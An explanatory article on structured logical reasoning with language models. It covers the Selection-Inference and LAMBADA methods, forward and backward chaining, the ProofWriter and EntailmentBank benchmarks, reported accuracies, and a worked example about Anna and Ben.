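# Selection-inference and backward chaining: structured reasoning with language models

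## What do forward and backward chaining mean?

Selection-inference and backward chaining are two methods for answering multi-step logical questions with a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Both methods replace one long answer with many short calls to the model, each with a narrow task, but they work in opposite directions. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) has the model start from the known statements and draw one conclusion at a time. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) has it start from the statement in question and work out what would have to be true for it to hold. Computer scientists called the first direction forward chaining and the second backward chaining decades before language models existed.

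### A small theory, worked by hand

A *fact* is a statement that the question gives as true, such as "Anna is kind". A *rule* is an if-then statement, whose if-part is the *antecedent* and whose then-part is the *consequent*. Rules are often worded differently in English. For example, "nice people are green" means "if someone is nice, then they are green". A question's facts and rules make up its *theory*, and the *goal* is the statement to prove or disprove. The goal is judged using only the theory, even if the theory includes unrealistic rules like the one about green people.

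Here is a theory with three facts and four rules.

- Facts: Anna is kind. Anna is young. Ben is tall.
- Rule 1: Kind and young people are nice.
- Rule 2: Nice people are green.
- Rule 3: Tall people are loud.
- Rule 4: Loud people are not green.

The goal is "Anna is green".

In forward chaining, the reasoner (a person or a program) finds a rule whose antecedent the known facts satisfy, adds the consequent to the known facts, and repeats until it derives the goal or no rule yields anything new. Anna is kind and young, so rule 1 gives "Anna is nice". Rule 2 then gives "Anna is green", which is the goal. But a reasoner that doesn't use the goal to choose rules could equally start with Ben, and derive "Ben is loud" by rule 3 and "Ben is not green" by rule 4. If it continues until no rule yields anything new, it derives four new facts from this theory, only two of which the proof needs.

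In backward chaining, the reasoner begins with "Anna is green" and checks the facts. None matches, so it looks for a rule with a matching consequent. Rule 2's consequent matches if the unnamed person in the rule is Anna. This kind of matching, called *unification*, finds values for the variables that make the goal and the consequent identical. The reasoner then uses Rule 2 to replace the goal with a *sub-goal*, "Anna is nice". Rule 1 would establish that, and its antecedent requires Anna to be kind and young. Both are facts, so the reasoner finishes the proof after one sub-goal and two facts, without considering Ben.

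Forward and backward chaining find the same proof here, which applies rule 1 and then rule 2. The proof has a *depth* of two, meaning two successive rule applications, which many papers call "two hops". A goal that is already one of the facts has depth zero.

For the goal "Ben is green", rule 2 leads back to "Ben is nice", and rule 1 leads from there to "Ben is kind". The search stops there because no fact or rule establishes that Ben is kind. This failure alone doesn't show that Ben isn't green, but rules 3 and 4 do, because Ben is tall, therefore loud, and therefore not green. The theory contradicts the goal, so the verdict is *disproved*, whereas for Anna it was *proved*. If the goal is instead "Ben is kind", the verdict is *unknown*, because no fact settles it and no rule has "kind" or "not kind" as its consequent.

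That third verdict depends on an *open-world* assumption, under which a statement that nobody can prove may still be true. Under a *closed-world* assumption, the theory is complete, so whatever it does not imply is false. People read railway timetables this way when they conclude that a train that isn't listed doesn't run. Under this assumption, "Ben is kind" is false. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) uses the closed-world assumption for RuleTaker, a large collection of machine-generated logic puzzles. In one puzzle, Bob is round, and people who are both young and round are kind. The answer to "Bob is kind" is "false" only because nothing shows that Bob is young.

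A closed world also makes rule 4 superfluous, because "Ben is green" comes out false without it.

### Where the two strategies come from

Both directions go back to the rule-based systems of the 1970s. OPS5, a programming language that Charles Forgy developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1970s, ran forwards from data, and engineers used it to build an expert system that configured VAX computers. Backward chaining became the inference method of logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the user poses a goal. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) dates the first version of Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, to 1972. A standard Prolog system tries rules from top to bottom and sub-goals from left to right. It follows one line of proof as far as it can and, if that fails, returns to the most recent choice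 with untried options. Robert Kowalski described the underlying procedure, SLD resolution, in 1974.

A program of this kind, called a *solver*, applies its rules exactly, but it needs them in formal notation. Alain Colmerauer, one of Prolog's creators, had wanted a machine that could hold a conversation, yet in 2020 Clark and colleagues could still point to few systems that reliably turned several sentences of ordinary English into a formal theory. A language model can read the English directly, but it was not yet known whether it could also do the logic.

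### Chain-of-thought, and where it went wrong

The simplest way to get a language model to reason in several steps is to have it write them down. An ordinary prompt contains a few solved examples, each a question with its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds the working to each example. In one, Roger starts with 5 tennis balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then imitates this format. When asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6, a model with the ordinary prompt answered 27. With the worked example, it wrote out the subtraction and the addition and got 9. This method is called *chain-of-thought*, and it produces the reasoning and the answer in one continuous output.

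The technique more than doubled the largest models' scores on a benchmark of school-level word problems. It helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts); smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps. When Wei and colleagues had the models write the steps after the answer instead, the gain disappeared, which suggests that writing the steps first helped the models reach the answer.

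Logic was harder for language models. Creswell and colleagues tested DeepMind's Gopher models on 50 reasoning tasks, without chain-of-thought, and found them fairly good at drawing a single conclusion from one or two statements. Scores fell when irrelevant facts were mixed in with the relevant ones, and as questions required more steps. On the 38 multiple-choice tasks, the largest model, with 280 billion parameters, averaged only 13.6% above chance. Increasing model size also improved performance less on logic than on other language tasks.

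Writing out the steps did not remove the difficulty, but Saparov and He (2022) located it in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. They built a test set, PrOntoQA, whose sentences are so regular that a program can parse a model's chain-of-thought and check every step. In a typical item, the model is given that every cat is a carnivore, carnivores are not herbivorous, carnivores are mammals, mammals are warm-blooded, and Fae is a cat. It must then answer whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true or false. This proof takes two steps, and others take one, three or five. The version that later work on chaining mostly uses replaces the real categories with invented words such as "wumpus", so that knowledge about cats doesn't help.

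The best model they tested, an InstructGPT model from OpenAI, wrote mostly sound steps. On five-step questions with invented words, 93.2% of its steps followed strictly from what came before. If errors occurred independently at that rate, about 70% of five-step proofs would be error-free. Yet when the rules were listed in the reverse of the order used in the proof, accuracy on five-step questions fell to chance.

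Most failed proofs first went wrong at a step that was valid but didn't help answer the question. For example, "Fae is a carnivore" implies that Fae is a mammal, but that doesn't help with the question about herbivores. The longer the model spent off the correct proof, the less likely it was to return to it. The pattern was the same when prompts included examples of a search recovering from such steps. So these 2022 models mainly struggled to choose which inference to make. Forward and backward chaining are both procedures for making that choice.

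### ProofWriter, ParaRules and EntailmentBank

Most experiments on chaining with language models use ProofWriter, a dataset that Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) derived from RuleTaker. They fixed some faults in how it handled negation and added an open-world version. A program generates a small random theory, derives everything that follows from it, picks questions of various depths, and writes the theory and questions in template English. Theories that contradict themselves are excluded. For example, if Anna were also tall, the theory above would make her both green and not green. The dataset has five sets of about 100,000 questions each, and the hardest has questions up to depth five.

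In a sample item, the goal is "Charlie is quiet". The relevant facts are that Charlie is blue and big, and the item also includes facts about Erin and Dave. The rules needed are that blue people are kind, kind people are young, and big, young people are quiet. The proof applies these three rules in sequence, so its depth is three.

Template English is stiff, so the ParaRules version has about 2,400 theories that crowdworkers rewrote in their own words. "Bob is cold" became "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold". The rewriting lost some precision. *AbductionRules* (2022), a paper on a related data set, gives an example in which the statements that Charlie is green and rough became "Charlie has green teeth and rough skin". A strict reader could dispute that the two mean the same thing. Kazemi and colleagues found rewritten rules in which the antecedent and consequent were mixed up,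 and corrected 500 items by hand before using them.

EntailmentBank is a different sort of test, built from 1,840 grade-school science questions and their answers. For *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) had trained annotators write out, as a tree, how each answer follows from simple facts. In one example, the question is which property of a chocolate bar changed when it melted in the sun, and the answer is its shape. One branch of the tree shows that solid chocolate has a definite shape, another shows that melted chocolate has a variable one, and together they give the answer. The trees average 3.2 steps. Each step has to be something "a person would typically infer", which is a looser standard than logical proof, and no solver can certify it.

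### Right verdicts with wrong proofs

Researchers score these tests by *label accuracy*, the share of questions with the right verdict, and *proof accuracy*, the share of inspected answers whose written reasoning is correct. In *SymBa*, Lee and Hwang (2024) require every step to be correct and relevant.

A model can reach the right verdict through a wrong proof because there are so few verdicts to choose from. Suppose a model's proof is that Ben is not nice, and therefore not green. It is right to reject "Ben is green", but the proof is invalid because under rule 2 all nice people are green, and people who aren't nice can be green too. With two possible verdicts, random guessing gets about half the questions right. Guessing is much less likely to work on a word problem whose answer is a number, and on those problems Wei and colleagues found sound reasoning behind 48 of 50 correct answers.

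The results were very different on true-or-false logic questions. Kazemi and colleagues took 50 depth-five ProofWriter questions that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, had answered correctly using chain-of-thought, and read the proofs. Only 28% of the proofs were correct. The sample is small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 42%, but even 42% would be poor. The most common error was inventing facts. For example, when asked whether the bear likes the cow, the model cited a fact that the bear likes the cow, although no such fact had been given.

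A model can also score well on ProofWriter just by checking whether the goal contains the word "not". With the unknown cases removed, as they were here, most goals containing "not" are disproved and most goals without it are proved.

Training on the task does not close the gap between correct answers and correct proofs. Tafjord and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on open-world questions up to depth three to produce the answer and proof together. When tested at depth five, it gave the right answer 93.7% of the time but a correct proof only 35.1% of the time.

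Saparov and He viewed label accuracy more favorably. Across their 48 experiments, it correlated with the most lenient of their proof measures, and they judged it a fair measure of reasoning. The disagreement is partly due to their data, since they had added distracting sentences to PrOntoQA to block shortcuts. Their definition of a correct proof also contributed, because it accepted any proof that contained a sound path, even if there were errors outside that path. A label score is therefore about as trustworthy as the test set behind it, and ProofWriter's label scores are less trustworthy than PrOntoQA's.

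Proof accuracy is also hard to measure. Reading proofs by hand is slow, which is why the samples contain only 30 or 50, and automatic comparison with a model answer can reject valid proofs. When Dalvi and colleagues checked 50 machine-written EntailmentBank trees by hand, they accepted 58%, compared with about 36% by automatic matching, largely because the same facts can be combined into a valid tree in different ways.

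## How does selection-inference work, and how well did it answer?

Selection-inference splits each step of forward chaining between two calls to a language model. The first, the *selection module*, picks a rule and the facts to use with it. The second, the *inference module*, writes down what follows from them. Creswell and colleagues used the same model for both modules, changing only the prompt, and at first did not train it further.

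### The loop and its two prompts

Each round goes as follows:

1. The selection module receives the theory and the question, and returns a rule and one or more facts from the theory.
2. The inference module receives only that selection, and returns a new statement.
3. The program adds the new statement to the theory, so that later rounds can select it.

Let Cₜ be the theory at round t and q the question. Then the selection is sₜ = Select(Cₜ, q), the new statement is fₜ = Infer(sₜ), and the next theory is Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {fₜ}. Infer receives only sₜ, not q, because a model that has just read "Is Anna green?" might write "Anna is green" whatever the selected statements are.

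The program runs a fixed number of rounds and takes the last inference as the answer. Creswell and colleagues left it to later work to determine when the program should stop.

Both prompts contain five solved examples. Each example in the selection prompt has a theory, a question and a selection in a set wording: a rule, then "We know that", then the facts, then "Therefore,". The examples in the inference prompt leave out the theory and question and give only a selection, in the same wording, and its conclusion. For questions that take several steps, the selection examples must include both early and final steps, because a good first selection often shares no words with the goal.

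The program selects statements from the theory by scoring each one with the language model. A statement's score is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to its words as a continuation of the prompt. The program appends the statement with the highest score to the prompt, then scores all the statements again to select the next one. Creswell and colleagues used this method because the model often made up facts when they let it write the selection itself. Scoring ensures that every selected statement comes from the theory, though the selection module can still choose badly.

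Some rules need one fact and others need two. For ProofWriter, the program selected at most two facts. It also included "Therefore," among the candidates and stopped selecting if that scored highest.

Creswell and colleagues argue in the 2023 ICLR version of the paper that scoring every statement need not take much computation, because a model can process all the words of an existing sentence at once but has to write new text one piece at a time. They conclude that selection-inference can take no more computation than chain-of-thought. They estimate this from the amount of text involved and give no measured running times.

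### The Anna and Ben theory in two rounds

Suppose the goal is "Anna is green" and the program is set to run for two rounds.

In the first round, the selection module receives the five examples, the three facts, the four rules and the question. The program scores all seven statements, and "Kind and young people are nice" scores highest. The program appends this rule and the words "We know that", then scores the statements again and gets "Anna is kind". A third scoring gives "Anna is young", which reaches the limit of two facts.

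**Round 1, inference.** The prompt now ends with "Kind and young people are nice. We know that Anna is kind and Anna is young. Therefore,". The module writes "Anna is nice", and the program adds this to the theory as an eighth statement.

**Round 2, selection.** With the larger theory, the module selects "Nice people are green" and "Anna is nice".

**Round 2, inference.** The module writes "Anna is green". The program finds that this matches the goal and answers "true".

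Suppose that round 1 had selected "Tall people are loud" and "Ben is tall". The inference, "Ben is loud", would be valid but irrelevant to the goal. The remaining round could at best derive "Anna is nice", one step short of the goal. The program would then answer "false", because Creswell and colleagues counted a ProofWriter goal as false whenever no derived statement matched it.

That convention can give the system credit for poor reasoning when the goal is false. For "Ben is green", a good run derives "Ben is loud" and then "Ben is not green", finds no match and answers "false". A run that spent both rounds on irrelevant inferences about Anna would also answer "false" and be marked correct.

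### Ten tasks, five examples in the prompt

Creswell and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks. Five were ProofWriter sets of depth zero, one, two, three and five, without the unknown cases. The other five came from bAbI, a set of simple machine-generated puzzles. Three of these are stories about people who move between rooms, sometimes carrying objects, and the answer depends on one, two or three facts. The fourth tests deduction by asking what Emily is afraid of, if Emily is a cat and cats are afraid of wolves. The fifth tests induction by asking what color Greg the lion is, if Brian is also a lion and is white.

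The main model had 7 billion parameters and came from DeepMind's Gopher family. Selection-inference on this model was compared with direct answering and chain-of-thought, both on the same model and on one with 280 billion parameters. The chain-of-thought prompts contained the same five examples with the same reasoning. An answer counted as correct only if its text matched the expected answer exactly.

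| Method | 7 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 2.94% | 31.19% |
| Chain-of-thought | 41.32% | 44.03% |
| Selection-inference | 58.75% | not reported |

The small model with selection-inference therefore beat a model 40 times its size. It scored 17 points higher than the same model with chain-of-thought, or about 1.4 times as high, although the paper's introduction describes this as almost double.

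The 2.94% is a poor baseline because half of the tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that scores 3% is mostly failing to answer in the required form. When the same 7-billion-parameter model only had to choose from a list of answers, it scored 57.31%, and the larger model scored 51.45%. Creswell and colleagues report that selection-inference was still significantly better (p = 0.012), and note that it had to generate the answer itself, which is harder than choosing one. On ProofWriter, though, the matching rule turned every output into either "true" or "false", so generating an answer was not much harder than choosing one.

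The conference version changes some of these figures and cuts the initial survey of logic tasks from 50 to 46. Selection-inference and chain-of-thought keep the same scores, but the larger model's score when asked directly rises to 33.84%. The scores for choosing among listed answers rise to 59.21% for the small model and 52.94% for the large one. Although 59.21% is slightly above selection-inference's 58.75%, Creswell and colleagues still call choosing from a list significantly worse, with the same p-value. Selection-inference clearly beat chain-of-thought in both versions, but the evidence that it beat choosing from a list is weak.

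The average is also weak evidence of how well the method handles long chains of reasoning. The program ran a single round on every task except a two-round version of bAbI induction and the three deeper ProofWriter sets, which required repeated rounds. Selection-inference answered every bAbI deduction question correctly and was significantly ahead on ProofWriter at depths zero and one, but its lead shrank as depth increased.

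The prompted system scored 57.93% on ProofWriter as a whole. ProofWriter pairs each statement with its negation, so a program that always answered "false" would get about 50%. The system also had some help, because the number of rounds was set to the depth of the question, which a user would not normally know. Extra rounds improved the score at depth one but helped less at depth two, because the selection module kept making similar selections.

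In the two-round induction task, the system recovered from an unhelpful inference. Asked for Greg's color, it first inferred that swans are often gray, which didn't help, and then that lions are often white, which was what it needed. A useless inference uses up a round but doesn't remove anything from the theory, so the system can recover if it has rounds left.

### Training the modules separately

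Creswell and colleagues also tried *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. They fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on single selections from ProofWriter and another on single inferences.

Fine-tuning allowed a faster selection method. The program numbers the statements, and the selection module writes only labels, such as "sent 4. We know that sent 2 and sent 1." The program then replaces each label with the matching statement. As with scoring, the module cannot introduce an invented fact, but it now makes its selection in one go.

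The inference module passed 99% accuracy after 300 training steps. The selection module trained for 40,000 steps over 50 hours and reached more than 80% accuracy for most depths. Accuracy on ProofWriter questions rose from 57.93% to 78.95%. The prompted baselines scored far lower, but they had no comparable training, so comparing against them doesn't show how much of the gain came from splitting the task.

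### Knowing when to stop

In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) kept the two fine-tuned modules and the sentence labels, and added two more fine-tuned models. They used Chinchilla, a newer DeepMind model, again with 7 billion parameters. They trained each component separately, and none on the accuracy of the final answers.

One addition, the *halter*, decides after each round whether to stop. In its full form, it first receives the question and the latest inference, and predicts whether the inference is enough to answer the question. If so, it receives a second prompt with the inference and the possible answers, but not the question, and picks the answer that best matches the inference. If not, the system runs another round, or answers "Unknown" if no rounds remain.

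In one example, the question is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The theory includes three statements: a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes, airports have runways, and congestion usually decreases as the number of pathways increases. In the first round, the model infers that an airport runway is a kind of pathway. In the second, it infers that more runways at an airport usually mean less congestion. The halter uses this to pick "increasing the number of runways at the airport" from four options.

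On ProofWriter, a simpler halter reads the latest inference with the question and answers "true", "false" or "Unknown" in one stage. The tests again excluded goals that the theory neither proves nor disproves, so "Unknown" always meant that the system had failed to reach an answer, and it counted as an error.

Excluding the questions the system said it couldn't answer, its accuracy was almost perfect at every ProofWriter depth. The earlier system answered "false" whenever it failed to find a proof, so this is an improvement for users who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

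### Searching over several traces

The other addition, a *value function*, lets the system follow more than one line of reasoning. It is another fine-tuned language model, and it estimates the probability that the latest step in a partial reasoning trace is correct. Creswell and Shanahan trained it on steps from reference proofs, labeled "correct", and on damaged versions of them, labeled "incorrect". To make a damaged step, they replaced one supporting statement with a random one from the theory and had the inference module draw a conclusion. In the Anna theory, a damaged step might start from "Kind and young people are nice", "Anna is kind" and "Ben is tall".

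The value function guides a *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number B of the best partial traces:

1. From an empty trace, the two modules generate P candidate steps.
2. The value function scores the candidates, and the program keeps the best B.
3. The modules generate P continuations for each trace that remains, making B × P in all.
4. The program again keeps the best B, and repeats until every trace has halted.

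If B is two, the program can keep both "Anna is nice" and "Ben is loud" after the first round. Only the Anna trace leads to "Anna is green", but following the Ben trace no longer uses up the only attempt. The extra attempts require more computation, so *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) groups both DeepMind systems with methods that improve answers by doing more work when the question is asked.

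Creswell and Shanahan compared their system with three others of the same size. One wrote the whole proof and then the answer in a single output. Another wrote only the proof in a single output and left the answer to the halter. The third was EntailmentWriter, the proof-writing model of Dalvi and colleagues, extended to give an answer. These are the accuracies on ProofWriter:

| System | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Overall |
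|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter with answer | 50.4% | 55.3% | 52.2% | 56.0% | 53.5% |
| Proof and answer in one output | 70.9% | 65.0% | 65.5% | 60.4% | 65.4% |
| Proof in one output, halter | 97.0% | 93.1% | 84.8% | 44.6% | 79.9% |
| Proof in one output, halter, search | 98.7% | 96.0% | 90.3% | 56.8% | 85.4% |
| Selection-inference, halter | 98.3% | 94.1% | 82.4% | 38.4% | 78.3% |
| Selection-inference, halter, search | 99.4% | 98.1% | 92.0% | 63.4% | 88.1% |

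Search made little difference at depth one, where there was little left to gain. At depth five it raised selection-inference from 38.4% to 63.4%. A value function trained on science questions instead of ProofWriter did almost as well, at 61.7%, so it had learned something more general than ProofWriter's patterns.

Without search, selection-inference did slightly worse, both overall and at depth five, than the model that used the same halter but wrote its whole proof at once. So once the models had been trained on the task, splitting each step in two did not by itself produce more correct answers. The split helped when combined with search, which added 25 points at depth five for selection-inference and 12 for the whole-proof model.

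The 38.4% is below the roughly 50% that random guessing would get, but nearly all of the system's errors were "Unknown" answers. If it had guessed in those cases, it would have scored roughly 69% without search and 82% with it. Those figures are fairer to compare with the 60.4% scored by the model that always gave an answer.

EntailmentBank was harder. Creswell and Shanahan turned its science questions into a multiple-choice test with two versions. Task 1 supplies only the facts needed to answer the question, and Task 2 adds irrelevant ones.

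| System | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter with answer | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| Proof and answer in one output | 64.6% | 7.8% |
| Proof in one output, halter | 78.5% | 60.3% |
| Proof in one output, halter, search | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Selection-inference, halter | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| Selection-inference, halter, search | 83.2% | 72.9% |
| Reference proof, halter | 88.8% | 88.8% |

The last row shows how often the halter chose the right answer when given a perfect proof. Even then, it failed on about 11% of questions, whereas on ProofWriter it was right 100% of the time. With search, selection-inference matched the single-output proofs on Task 1 and scored about three points lower on Task 2. Creswell and Shanahan base their case for selection-inference on these tasks on the quality of its traces, since the single-output model often cited facts that were not in the theory.

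### Selection is the weak part

Creswell and colleagues examined their prompted system's outputs and concluded that it failed mainly at selection. The fine-tuned accuracies, above 99% for inference and a little above 80% for selection, are consistent with this. So is a small check in the conference version, in which two of the authors read 50 traces from each bAbI task. They judged all the selections valid on the deduction task and the easiest of the room stories, but only 24% valid on the stories that depend on two facts and 12% on those that depend on three. Saparov and He had found the same pattern in chain-of-thought, where models made sound individual steps but chose unhelpful ones.

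The gap between 99% and 80% may be somewhat exaggerated, because a selection counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, even though a goal can have more than one valid proof. An inference from a given rule and its facts, by contrast, usually has only one natural wording.

Creswell and Shanahan's inference figures on ProofWriter, between 99.9% and 100%, cover only valid selections. When the selected facts don't satisfy the selected rule, the inference module tends to draw the rule's conclusion anyway. In one published trace from the original fine-tuned system, the rule was that if Erin is smart and rough, then Erin is white, but the selected facts were that Erin is green and rough. Nothing in the theory makes Erin smart, but the module still concluded that Erin is white. The conclusion was true only because another rule made all rough things white.

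The value function doesn't reliably catch such steps. Creswell and Shanahan list the ten ProofWriter traces it scored highest, and three of them contain the same kind of error. In one, the rule is that if something is green and needs the mouse, the mouse eats the cow. The selected facts are that the dog is green and that the bald eagle needs the mouse. The rule requires the same animal to meet both conditions, so this is a failure of unification. All three traces still ended in the right answer.

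Some correct traces also get low scores. Four of the five lowest-scoring traces match the reference proof step for step. Their goals all have an odd form, such as "The cow likes the cow", which may explain the low scores.

Inference is also less dependable outside template English. On EntailmentBank, an automatic comparison accepted only 64% of the inferences drawn from valid selections. Some of the rejected ones were probably good paraphrases, but others were plainly wrong. In a sample in the conference version, the system combined the statement that the sun is a star with one about how long a planet takes to orbit its star, and concluded that the sun revolves around the earth once a year. The claim that selection is the weak part therefore holds best for puzzles like ProofWriter, where each inference is nearly mechanical.

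### What five steps at 80% would give

If each selection is right 80% of the time and a proof needs five right selections in a row, the chance of completing it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This is not far from the 38.4% that selection-inference scored at depth five without search. Raising selection accuracy to 90% would increase the chance to 59%. Including an inference accuracy of 99% lowers the 33% only to 31%, so perfect inference would add almost nothing.

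The match is only suggestive, partly because the figures come from different models. The selection accuracy is for the Gopher-family model in the original paper, and the 38.4% is for the Chinchilla model in the later one.

The calculation also assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state these assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, which uses the same formula, pᵗ for t steps of accuracy p. They tested models on a long running sum, in which each turn adds a number from a list. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. When they inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, later mistakes became more common, except in models trained to reason at length before answering.

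Creswell and Shanahan's scores show that the individual steps of a deep problem were harder, on average, than those of a shallow one. If all steps were equally hard, the 98.3% score at depth one would imply a score of about 92% at depth five. The actual scores without search imply an average success rate per step of 98% at depth one, 97% at depth two, 94% at depth three and 83% at depth five. Creswell and colleagues had noticed this pattern in training, and explained that the early selections in a deep problem require planning.

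Recovery has the opposite effect. The halter allows more rounds than the proof strictly needs, so a wasted selection doesn't always make the proof fail, though the formula assumes it does. Mistaken inferences do more damage because they enter the theory as if they were given facts, and a later selection can build on them.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) addressed the planning problem directly in *Explicit Planning Helps Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. Their system, LEAP, also alternates between selecting statements and deducing a new one, but before it commits to a selection, it tries out a few further rounds and checks whether any of the resulting statements would establish the goal. If the goal is "Anna is green", LEAP would select facts about Anna over facts about Ben, because only the trial run from Anna's facts produces a statement that establishes the goal. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5,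 LEAP significantly outperformed chain-of-thought on PrOntoQA.

Looking ahead makes LEAP do 1 + 2BD times as much work as the same system without planning, where B is the number of traces in the beam and D is the number of trial rounds for each option. With five traces and two rounds, that is 21 times as much. Looking ahead also caused a new kind of error. When the goal was false, the search tended to find a statement that only resembled it, and the model that checks for success classified this as a proof. Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by training the checking model on such false proofs. They compare their system to a mixture of forward and backward chaining, because it derives new facts from old ones but uses the goal to decide which ones to derive.

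## How does a language model chain backwards from a goal?

LAMBADA divides the work between an ordinary program and a language model. The program does the backward chaining by keeping track of the goal and its sub-goals, choosing which to try next, and deciding when to stop. It calls the model only to answer small questions about English sentences, such as whether a certain rule could establish a certain goal. Kazemi and colleagues designed LAMBADA for questions that come with all the facts and rules they need. Two other systems from 2022, Entailer and NELLIE, chain backwards without any supplied rules, so a language model has to propose what would establish the goal.

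### LAMBADA's four modules

All four modules use the same model, Google's PaLM, with different solved examples in the prompt and no extra training.

*Fact check* looks for a fact that proves or disproves the goal, using two model calls. In the first, the model picks the fact most relevant to the goal. In the second, it sees only that fact and the goal, and states whether the fact is equivalent to the goal, its negation, or neither. If the answer is "neither", the program removes the fact from the list and repeats both calls once, in case the first pick was poor.

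*Rule selection* finds the rules whose consequent matches the goal, which is the unification step. The model first reduces every rule to its consequent in a shorthand, so that "Rough, nice people are red" becomes "(is; red)". The shorthand doesn't depend on the goal, so the program generates it only once per theory. The model then marks each rule as applicable to the goal or not. Negation doesn't matter at this stage, so "Loud people are not green" counts as applicable to the goal "Ben is green".

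*Goal decomposition* takes one of the selected rules and writes out the sub-goals. From "Kind and young people are nice" and the goal "Anna is nice", it should produce "Anna is kind" and "Anna is young".

*Sign agreement* handles negation, which rule selection ignored. The model labels the rule's consequent and the goal as positive or negated, and reports whether they agree. If the sub-goals hold, the rule proves the goal when the signs agree and disproves it when they disagree.

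### The search

The program receives a theory, a goal and a depth limit D, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run fact check on the goal. If a fact proves or disproves it, return that verdict.
2. If D is zero, return "unknown".
3. Run rule selection, and sort the selected rules from shortest to longest.
4. Take the first rule, break the goal into sub-goals, and run this whole procedure on each sub-goal with a limit of D − 1.
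5. If every sub-goal comes back as proved, run sign agreement and return "proved" or "disproved". As soon as one sub-goal fails, drop the rule and go back to step 4 with the next one.
6. If no rules are left, return "unknown".

Because step 4 runs the whole procedure again, the search is *depth-first*, like Prolog's.

The depth limit, D, ensures that backward chaining stops, whereas selection-inference needed either a preset number of rounds or a model trained to detect when to stop. Someone still has to choose D, and if it is too low, the program returns "unknown" for some goals that have a proof.

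Kazemi and colleagues put shorter rules first because these tend to have fewer conditions, and so fewer sub-goals that can fail. The order doesn't change which proofs exist, but a good order means fewer calls to the model, and so fewer chances for error.

The program also saves calls by storing the answers of individual modules and its verdicts on sub-goals, since the same sub-goal often comes up several times. Whether it can reuse a verdict depends on the depth limit. If it has proved a sub-goal with a limit of one, that verdict also holds for any higher limit. An "unknown" with a limit of one holds only for limits of one and zero, because a deeper search might still find a proof.

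The other feature is a loop check. Suppose the Anna and Ben theory had a fifth rule, "Green people are nice". A search for "Ben is green" would lead to "Ben is nice", then back to "Ben is green", and so on until it reached the depth limit. LAMBADA keeps a list of the goals on the current line of proof and abandons a branch when one of them recurs. It recognizes only exact repeats, so in one published trace, where the negation of the original goal came up as a sub-goal, the program kept searching below it even though that could not have helped.

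### Anna and Ben again

Recall that Anna is kind and young, that Ben is tall, and that the rules are:

- Rule 1: Kind and young people are nice.
- Rule 2: Nice people are green.
- Rule 3: Tall people are loud.
- Rule 4: Loud people are not green.

In this example, the goal is "Anna is green", the depth limit is two, and every module is assumed to answer correctly. Fact check finds no fact that settles the goal. Rule selection returns rules 2 and 4, since both have consequents about being green, and rule 2 goes first because it is one word shorter. Goal decomposition gives the sub-goal "Anna is nice".

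The limit is now one. Fact check again finds nothing, rule selection returns rule 1, and the new sub-goals are "Anna is kind" and "Anna is young". With the limit at zero, the program can use only fact check, which is enough because both sub-goals are facts. Sign agreement finds that rule 1 and "Anna is nice" are both positive, so "Anna is nice" is proved. Rule 2 and "Anna is green" are also both positive, so "Anna is green" is proved too, and the program returns "proved" without trying rule 4.

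"Ben is green" takes longer, because the first rule leads nowhere.

| Limit | Goal | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ben is green | No fact settles it. Rules 2 and 4 apply. Rule 2 gives the sub-goal "Ben is nice". |
| 1 | Ben is nice | No fact settles it. Rule 1 gives "Ben is kind" and "Ben is young". |
| 0 | Ben is kind | No fact settles it, and the limit is zero: unknown. Rule 1 fails, and so does rule 2. |
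| 2 | Ben is green | Rule 4 is next, and gives "Ben is loud". |
| 1 | Ben is loud | No fact settles it. Rule 3 gives "Ben is tall". |
| 0 | Ben is tall | This is a fact: proved. |
| 1 | Ben is loud | Rule 3 and the goal are both positive: proved. |
| 2 | Ben is green | Rule 4 is negated and the goal is positive: disproved. |

The program never checks whether Ben is young, because rule 1 fails as soon as the program can't show that he is kind. With a depth limit of one, it would also have failed to show that Ben is loud and returned "unknown".

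The proof about Anna takes 19 calls to the language model and the disproof about Ben takes 28, counting both calls in each round of fact check. Fact check makes nearly two-thirds of these calls, often just to establish that no fact settles a goal.

### Which module fails

Kazemi and colleagues tested each module separately on about 100 ProofWriter examples. They counted a rule selection as correct only if it included every applicable rule, and a decomposition only if it included every sub-goal.

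With the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model, sign agreement was nearly perfect. Fact check was right 94% of the time when it could pick only one fact, and nearly always when it could pick a second. Rule selection did worst, and goal decomposition was second worst. Selection was also the weak part of selection-inference, so both directions of chaining were weakest at choosing what to use.

Missing a rule doesn't always change the answer. If rule selection overlooked rule 4 in the example above, the program would still prove that Anna is green, but for Ben it would run out of rules and return "unknown". LAMBADA's errors on full questions are consistent with this kind of failure. Its "proved" and "disproved" answers were mostly right, but it sometimes returned "unknown" when a proof or disproof existed.

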